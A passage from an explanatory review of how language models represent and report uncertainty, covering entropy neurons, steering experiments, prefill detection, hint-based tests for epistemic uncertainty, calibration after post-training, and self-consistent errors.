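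Induction heads may also be involved when long texts collapse into loops. To prevent these loops, Du and Tanaka-Ishii weakened patterns in the values that attention heads read from earlier positions. The location of these patterns fits a copying mechanism but isn't enough to identify the heads responsible.

### When the prompt contradicts what the model knows

If entropy neurons restrain copying, ablating them should make a model more likely to repeat false statements from its prompt. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model could copy "Italy", recall "France", or answer something else. The table shows how often ablating 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, a small open model, changed its answer to the copied one.

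| Original answer | Changed to copying, entropy neurons ablated | Changed to copying, random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled from training | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither recalled nor copied | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Entropy neurons influence copying, but they determine few answers. More than 99% of recalled answers stayed the same, so the role that the researchers call significant is only statistically significant. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the total effect was also harder to distinguish from chance, since 7% to 9% of random sets of neurons changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons did.

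The small effect is still informative because the models always chose the most likely token. Scaling all the logits by the same factor can't change that choice, so a changed answer means that the neurons also altered some logits relative to others, as one would expect from Xu's results.

### Why entropy neurons don't explain post-training

Post-training could narrow a model's distribution by weakening its entropy neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the ten clearest entropy neurons in base models with those in their post-trained versions. The two sets overlapped heavily, and the neurons' weights had nearly the same properties in both. The paper concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

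The comparison rules out the version of the explanation in which post-training removes or replaces the neurons. But the same neuron, with the same output weights, could still be much less active after a chat template than on web text. Recording the neurons' activity in both models, with and without the template, would test this.

### Representations of surprise and entropy

In the experiments mentioned earlier, G. and Lindsey looked for a cause further back in the network, in how the model represents what it has just read. They recorded hidden states at layer 21 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B. They sorted these states into bins by the surprise of the token just read and averaged the states in each bin, then repeated the process using the entropy of the upcoming prediction. In both cases the averages formed a curve ordered from low values to high. A researcher could estimate the surprise or entropy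 of a new state from its position along the curve.

This is only a correlation, so G. and Lindsey tested for causal influence by steering the model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states while it runs. Their vector pointed from the overall average towards the average of one bin.

| | Entropy representation | Surprise representation |
|---|---|---|
| Layers changed | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
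| Length of the push, relative to the bin's distance from the average | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Effect on output entropy | At most 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text, over bins from 0 to 0.93 nats | About as large as the range of the bins |

Pushing towards low-surprise bins narrowed the output distribution, and pushing towards high-surprise bins widened it. Damage to the network could explain the widening, because almost any disruption might make predictions less certain, but it doesn't explain the narrowing well.

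The entropy representation had almost no effect, although it was just as easy to read. This can happen because the average for a high-entropy bin includes anything that tends to accompany high entropy. For example, if many uncertain predictions came at the start of a sentence, the average would contain features of sentence openings. Adding those features mid-sentence wouldn't necessarily give the model more options for the next word.

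The comparison is imperfect because the surprise test also changed layers 21 to 39, where the entropy representation might have had more effect. The strength of the push is less likely to explain the difference, because it was three times as large in the entropy test.

The steering result supports the part of the surprise rule that links unexpected tokens to wider distributions. It doesn't explain why entropy also falls after tokens of average surprise under the chat template. G. and Lindsey also leave open how the surprise representation changes the output. It may do so through the entropy neurons. A researcher could test this by steering along the surprise direction while holding the final s constant. If most of the effect disappeared, the representation would be working through normalisation.

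The paper's main text and appendix also both report that the curves point in different directions for a base model reading web text and an instruction-tuned model reading its own replies, but they give inconsistent figures for how similar the curves' shapes are. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main text reports 0.2 to 0.5, while the appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of eight quantities.

To find out why, the researchers kept the instruction-tuned model and the chat format but replaced the model's replies with ones from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The directions for the model's own replies and the Qwen replies were still nearly unrelated, so the difference doesn't require a change of model or format. Authorship could explain it, but so could text quality, since such a small model may write worse replies.

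### Changing the stored prompt

A model that responds to surprise might also be able to report that someone else wrote the start of its reply. G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that there was a 50% chance its reply had a prefill, then asked it to answer a question, analyse its answer, and say whether it had been prefilled. It often detected short prefills, such as "Haggis is" after a request to think of a food.

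They then changed what the model had stored about the question. For every token, each attention head stores a key, which determines when later positions attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive. The researchers replaced the keys and values of the user's question with those from another question and left the reply unchanged.

| Original question | Reply | Stored question after the change | Verdict |
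|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | The model's own choice | Describe haggis | Changes from not prefilled to prefilled |
| Think of a food | Begins with the prefill "Haggis is" | Describe haggis | Changes from prefilled to not prefilled |

The change produced false detections in all eight subject areas when made at the right moment, but in only five when made at the first token. The opposite change was tested in five areas where the model reliably noticed short prefills. It lowered the probability of the "prefilled" verdict from starting values between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

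The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. So the model must use the stored question when it forms the verdict, not just a signal it recorded while writing.

G. and Lindsey also checked whether the verdict depends on the surprise and entropy representations. At each layer, they calculated how the replacement changed the attention heads' output, and split that change into a part along the surprise and entropy directions and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder alone reproduced the full effect. So the verdict and the change in output entropy have different causes, at least in this model, and a model's report that it noticed a prefill is not a readout of its surprise.

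The experiment is good causal evidence that the stored question affects the verdict, but weaker evidence for the researchers' interpretation that it contains the model's intended topic, which the model compares with the reply. A simpler comparison between question and answer would give the same results. An answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, while "Haggis is" is a natural way to begin a description. "Haggis is" is also an abrupt reply to "Think of a food", which could be why the model noticed the prefill.

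This test also doesn't show when the model commits to a topic after an open prompt. The replacement question names haggis, so its stored keys and values would contain the topic even if models never planned ahead. A better test would swap the stored keys and values of identically worded questions, taken from conversations where earlier messages had led the model to favour different foods.

### Telling a model to be more or less certain

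Users may be able to change the spread just by asking. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (ICML 2026) gave open models a choice between two options and told them to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Neither option was correct, so the models couldn't become more certain by working out the answer. Several models moved their entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit instructions worked better.

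The researchers then compared the models' internal activity under the opposing instructions and found a linear direction that separated the two. Steering along it changed the entropy even without any instruction about certainty, so the direction has a causal effect and does not just reflect the words "certain" and "uncertain" in the prompt. How moving along this direction changes the logits remains unexplained.

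This is compatible with the failure to steer along the entropy representation because the two methods select different activity. G. and Lindsey grouped states by the entropy that happened to follow, which picks up anything that accompanies it. Comparing opposite instructions picks out activity that changes when the model is told to alter its certainty.

Results can also depend on which entropy a study measures. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) built its steering vector from an entropy-weighted average of internal states, which is closer to G. and Lindsey's approach, yet the vector did change behaviour. However, the paper measured the entropy of an agent's final choice of action, estimated from 25 complete replies, rather than the entropy of the next token. Raising the temperature barely changed the action entropy, even when the replies became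 too garbled to contain a readable action. This suggests that the agent's reasoning largely determined the action, and that the vector affected that reasoning.

Uncertainty may lie along more than one direction. *U-Space* (2026) separates four categories of uncertainty and scores each of them at every token as a model reasons. Steering along these directions while the model processes the prompt can make it more uncertain, so the directions causally influence its uncertainty.

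None of this gives a model precise control over a distribution. The models in the two-option task only managed to raise or lower their entropy. Even a model that could set its entropy exactly would still have to favour the right option, because entropy is the same whichever option is more likely.

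## What a narrow distribution says about uncertainty

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is most likely, and it doesn't show what made that answer likely. A distribution can be narrow because the model has learned a fact, training gave it a habit, an earlier token settled the answer, or the prompt contains something to copy. Wide distributions also have several causes.

| Spread | Cause | Example |
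|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Knowledge | "The capital of France is" leads to "Paris" |
| Narrow | Learned habit | "Name a tree" leads to "oak" |
| Narrow | Arbitrary commitment | GPT-3.5 writes "Mia", then almost always answers "Mia Sara" |
| Narrow | Copying | After "Dr Okafor", a second "Dr" leads to "Okafor" |
| Wide | Ignorance | The year a village football club was founded |
| Wide | Several good answers | "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert" |
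| Wide | Ambiguous question | "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" (an anagram, or dyslexia) |

The desert example comes from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026). *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) discusses the example about letters.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, while aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced by more information. The usual example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin toss. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no added context allows a better forecast than 50%. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of a request to choose between A and B at random, which is clear but should still get varying answers. The distinction depends on how a researcher models the situation. *Extending Epistemic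 Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the toss.

Ambiguity doesn't fit neatly into either category because the user can remove it by clarifying the question, so Goloburda and colleagues treat it as a third source of uncertainty. How a model should respond depends on the source. A model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user means. If there are several good answers, it can give one.

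### A coin toss and an obscure date

Hints can separate some of these causes. Suppose a model gives heads and tails equal probability for the next toss of a fair coin, and gives 1871 and 1872 equal probability as the year a small club was founded. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.693 nats.

The researcher then adds an earlier document to each prompt. One reports that a previous toss landed heads, and the other gives the founding year as 1871. The previous toss doesn't affect the next one, so the coin probabilities should stay the same. The founding year is fixed, and the second document is evidence of it, so the model might raise the probability of 1871 to 0.9.

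| | Coin toss | Founding year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hinted answer, before and after | 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Entropy in nats, before and after | 0.693 to 0.693 | 0.693 to 0.325 |
| Mutual information between two answers (nats) | 0 | 0.368 |

The last row uses the model's own first answer as the hint for its second. Mutual information measures how much the first answer reduces uncertainty about the second:

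I = Σ p(y_1, y_2) ln [p(y_1, y_2) / (p(y_1) p(y_2))]

It is zero if the two answers are independent. For the founding year, it equals the fall in entropy, 0.693 − 0.325.

A hint of 1872 would have had the same effect in the other direction. So a model's response to a hint can indicate that it lacks a fact, but not which answer is right.

If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally plausible, one head should raise the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.67. The mutual information between the two tosses is then 0.057 nats. If the document reports the same toss the model is predicting, the outcome is already fixed and the hint should determine the prediction.

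### Testing whether a model adopts a hint

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, turned this idea into a test that needs no training or correct answers:

1. Give the model a prompt and record its most likely next tokens.
2. For each candidate token, build a new prompt from a document separator, the original prompt with the candidate added, another separator, and the original prompt again.
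3. Measure the next-token entropy after each new prompt.
4. Take the lowest of these entropies. A low value means that the model readily adopted at least one hint, which counts as a sign of ignorance.

The method assumes that a model copies a supplied answer more readily when it lacks a fact than when many continuations are possible. To show that a transformer can learn this behaviour, the researchers trained a small one on artificial questions with one-bit answers. Some questions had a fixed answer, while others got a new random answer each time. The first bit of the question showed which kind it was. After training, the model copied a supplied answer, correct or not, when the question had a fixed answer, and ignored it when the answer was random.

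Real text has no such label, so the researchers used a larger model as the reference. They classed a small model's uncertainty about a token as epistemic if the larger model was confident, and as roughly aleatoric if the larger model was also uncertain. They measured success by AUROC (0.5 for guessing), the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other.

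The hint test scored 0.68 to 0.71 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the small model and 0.61 with the 30-billion-parameter version. The small model's original entropy scored only 0.52 to 0.56, partly because the researchers compared tokens with similar starting entropies.

The test failed on Pythia, another family of base models, with scores of 0.53 to 0.54. Pythia tended to repeat whatever was in its context, so it adopted hints regardless of the kind of uncertainty. In one comparison with LLaMA, removing the separators lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.56. Random tokens used as hints still gave 0.61, so some of the signal may come from how readily the model copies anything at that position.

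Some of the hint test's apparent errors may come from using the larger model's uncertainty as the reference. One prompt gives a man's name and date of birth, then stops at the first digit of what appears to be his date of death. The larger model was uncertain, so the researchers classed the uncertainty as aleatoric and counted the hint test as wrong for treating it as epistemic. But a date of death is a fixed fact that both models probably lacked. Ahdritz and colleagues say that failures often occur where the larger model also lacks knowledge, so the published scores may understate how well the test works.

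### Repeating an answer in the prompt

*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (Abbasi-Yadkori et al., 2024) proposes a related method. As Staliūnaitė and colleagues describe it, the researcher asks the model a question, adds its answer to the prompt and asks again, over several rounds. The score is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the answers and the distribution they would have if they were independent. For two answers, this is the mutual information above. The method assumes that earlier answers don't affect later ones when the uncertainty is aleatoric.

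Repetition could also help with narrow distributions, where one hint may have little visible effect. Suppose a model gives the right answers to two questions a probability of 0.99 each, and the prompt repeats a wrong answer to each. If each repetition doubles the wrong answer's odds on the first question, the right answer still has a probability of 0.96 after two repetitions. If each repetition multiplies the odds by ten on the second question, the probability drops to 0.50, so the second answer is much easier to change even though both started at 0.99. A model that copies whatever the prompt repeats would change its answer to both questions, so the comparison needs a well-known fact as a control.

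Staliūnaitė and colleagues retested the mutual-information method on newer models, including Qwen3-14B. They scored it by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers first. Discarding answers at random scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Most TriviaQA questions have one answer, while many AmbigQA questions are ambiguous.

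| Measure | TriviaQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.204 | 0.014 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.421 |
| Highest answer probability | 0.738 | 0.483 |

Mutual information did worst on both datasets and was almost useless on AmbigQA, even though it is designed to ignore aleatoric uncertainty. One possible reason is that chat models avoid repeating themselves, as GPT-4o did when it could see the random digits it had already given. If a model switches to the other of two good answers 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.368 nats, the same as for the founding year, so you can't tell from the score whether a model copies its first answer or avoids it. Recording whether the earlier answer became more or less likely would separate the two cases.

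Staliūnaitė and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous, and used its output to adjust each measure. On TriviaQA, this raised the mutual-information score from 0.204 to 0.568. Replacing the classifier's predictions with the reference labels, which a Qwen model had generated, gave only 0.196. The researchers take gains like the first as evidence that separating ambiguity from ignorance makes errors easier to predict, but the classifier probably supplied some other information about errors, such as how difficult a question was.

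Methods that estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately have a similar problem. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tested a method that clarifies a question in several ways and compares the resulting answers. The method's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were substantially correlated, but less so when the interpretations were compared instead of the answers. Some of the correlation may be real, though, because questions about obscure subjects could also be vaguer.

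### Calibration

A hint test covers one question at a time. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match its accuracy over many questions. For example, when a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.7, 70% of them are correct.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

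| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.95 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

A model can have a low ECE even if its probabilities don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, the model above is right 71% of the time, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.71. Calibration errors within a bin can also cancel out, which lowers the ECE.

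*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using test cases whose exact probabilities can be calculated. Each case is a short memo about a paper under review, a company that might default, or an AI worker that might be leaking information. The memo leaves out some of the facts that determine the outcome, so the right forecast is a probability. The benchmark measures a forecast's error by its KL divergence from the exact probability. For one memo, the exact probability that the paper is accepted is 0.860, so a forecast of 0.860 has zero error and a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.29 nats. A model that always reports the overall acceptance rate is perfectly calibrated but still has a positive KL divergence if the memos are informative.

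### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are often well calibrated when predicting the next token, for example when choosing a letter on a multiple-choice test. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report among the early evidence for this, and ask whether it also holds for the meaning of whole answers.

They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the correct answer. They ran more than 650 experiments on four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

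Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Among three related 7-billion-parameter Mistral models, the base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were much better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to differences in training objectives. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of two-choice questions but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. Training on next-token prediction should make such an easy improvement, and supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss. DPO and reinforcement learning have other objectives, so they don't necessarily correct overconfidence.

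To make this improvement, the model needs to predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing. That is easy for a question about the capital of France but hard for a problem that takes many steps. The theory therefore doesn't predict that a model will be calibrated when it reasons before answering, and base models that did so on mathematics were underconfident. On one set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. A wide distribution of answers can therefore come from slips in the reasoning, even when the model usually finds the right method.

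To test the explanation, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on learned this more easily. This is a correlation, and easier questions might improve both calibration and the add-on's learning.

The theory also applies only to questions similar to the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on questions about common misconceptions, where a model may have learned to repeat the mistake.

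### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy detects errors by measuring how much sampled answers differ in meaning. It works well when a model guesses differently each time, but it can't detect a mistake that the model always repeats.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two cases. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested several ways of telling each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROC averaged over two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

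| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe of the model's hidden states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, with a probe of a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. A self-consistent error has only one group of answers, so its semantic entropy is zero. No correct answer can score lower, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5 if the same samples are used to identify the errors and to compute their entropy. Two of the eight results are slightly above 0.5, so the researchers probably used different samples or settings for the two steps.

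The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature. Suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, and its only alternative has 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat it is 83%, compared with 21% at temperature 1. Some errors that are self-consistent at a lower temperature would therefore probably vary at temperature 1, and semantic entropy could detect them.

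Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so semantic entropy may miss a larger share of errors as models improve. With the average scores above, its overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Models agree much more often when asked to name a tree or flower, perhaps because shared tendencies matter more when no answer is wrong.

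### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A user can also ask a model how confident it is. This requires no access to token probabilities and no repeated sampling.

Goloburda and colleagues compared 16 measures of uncertainty on matched questions. They started from questions with several answers, such as one about the main factions in the English Civil War. One version of each question asked for any valid answer, another was specific enough to have only one answer, and a third was too vague to answer without clarification. They made 539 such sets and tested five models, including GPT-4.1. The table gives PRR averaged over the models.

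| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Stated confidence was slightly better than the other two when there was one right answer, and it tended to improve with model size. It was much worse when several answers were acceptable. This is surprising because having several good answers spreads out the token probabilities but shouldn't lower a well-informed model's confidence in its own answer. The models may have given high confidence to nearly every answer on these questions, which would leave little basis for ranking them. Checking the spread of the stated numbers would test this.

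A model's stated confidence is also an output, and its distribution can be as narrow as that of any other output. A model that always outputs "95%" would be calibrated if 95% of its answers were right, but that figure wouldn't help a user identify the wrong ones.

When a model reasons before it answers, token probabilities can make the final answer look nearly certain just because of a choice the model made earlier, as in the "Mia Sara" example from Bigelow and colleagues. Sampling the whole reply several times gives a better estimate of the model's uncertainty, because that choice can differ between samples.

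### Whether a collapsed model has lost its uncertainty

If a post-trained model gives the same answer every time, it may have lost information about its uncertainty, or it may still have that information in a form that sampling doesn't reveal.

A model's logits can preserve the base model's uncertainty even when its samples hardly vary. The formula for raters' preference for typical text raises the probabilities of equally useful answers to a power γ, then rescales them to sum to 1. If a base model gives two such answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a γ of 3 raises the first to 0.93, which makes the model overconfident. A γ of 10 raises it to 0.9998, and 50 samples would almost always be identical. But if the answers are single tokens, a temperature of 10 turns 0.9998 back into 0.7, because the logits still contain the information needed to recover the original probabilities.

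A single temperature can undo the effect of training only if training sharpened every distribution by the same amount, rather than raising the probabilities of some answers and lowering others based on their rewards. To test this, a researcher could choose the temperature that gives the best calibration on half of a set of questions, then check whether it also gives good calibration on the other half.

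Changing the prompt recovers some information. In six of eight tests by Tan and colleagues, asking a model whether its answer was true detected self-consistent errors better than the answer's probability did. The average score of 0.66 is modest, but above chance. GPT-4o could also write down a 70/30 split that it couldn't sample, although in that case the prompt supplied the probabilities.

*ProbabilityBench* is a harder test, because the models have to work out the probabilities themselves. Dai and colleagues gave 16 current models 25 memos with known outcomes, then asked for the probability of a new outcome. Half of the models were general language models and half were "decision models", which are designed to return probabilities. Two general models had the lowest average errors, GPT-5.6 Terra for paper reviews and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the other two subjects. Post-training therefore doesn't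 prevent a model from reporting useful probabilities when a prompt asks for them. The test didn't measure whether the same models would sample outcomes at those rates.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's hidden states to predict something, such as whether an answer is wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues trained probes on a small LLaMA model to identify tokens on which a larger one would be confident. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, but about 0.8 on code.

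Those figures come from balanced test sets that left out borderline cases. On ordinary text, where the relevant tokens are rare, a related predictor found only 14% of them, and 30% of the tokens it flagged were false positives. The models tested were also mainly base models with wide distributions at the tested tokens, so the result is weak evidence about what information about uncertainty remains after a distribution collapses.

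Vera tested instruction-tuned models by training probes on the hidden state just before the first token of the reply. In some cases the probes predicted whether the answer would be right, even for a Qwen model whose accuracy had fallen when it was told to think step by step. But each test set had only about 40 problems, and the probes used tens of thousands of features. Several probes did much better on their training problems than on new ones, a sign of overfitting.

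Tan and colleagues' probes are more relevant because they detected self-consistent errors where sampling showed no uncertainty. The probes averaged 0.75 in the table above, even though the researchers trained and tested them on different sets of questions. This seems to show that the model retains a hidden signal of uncertainty.

Another result from Tan and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. They gave Qwen2.5-7B's answers to other models and trained probes on those models' hidden states. On self-consistent errors in science questions, a probe of Qwen's own hidden states scored 0.825. A probe of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from a different company scored 0.813, although that model hadn't written the answers.

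Most of the signal is therefore available to any model given the question and answer, so it might reflect an obscure subject or an implausible answer instead of the first model's uncertainty. Such a probe can still help catch errors, but it isn't good evidence that a collapsed model has kept its uncertainty. A stronger test would compare probes of a base model and its post-trained version on the same questions and answers, and check whether the post-trained model's probe predicts how often the base model would give a different answer.
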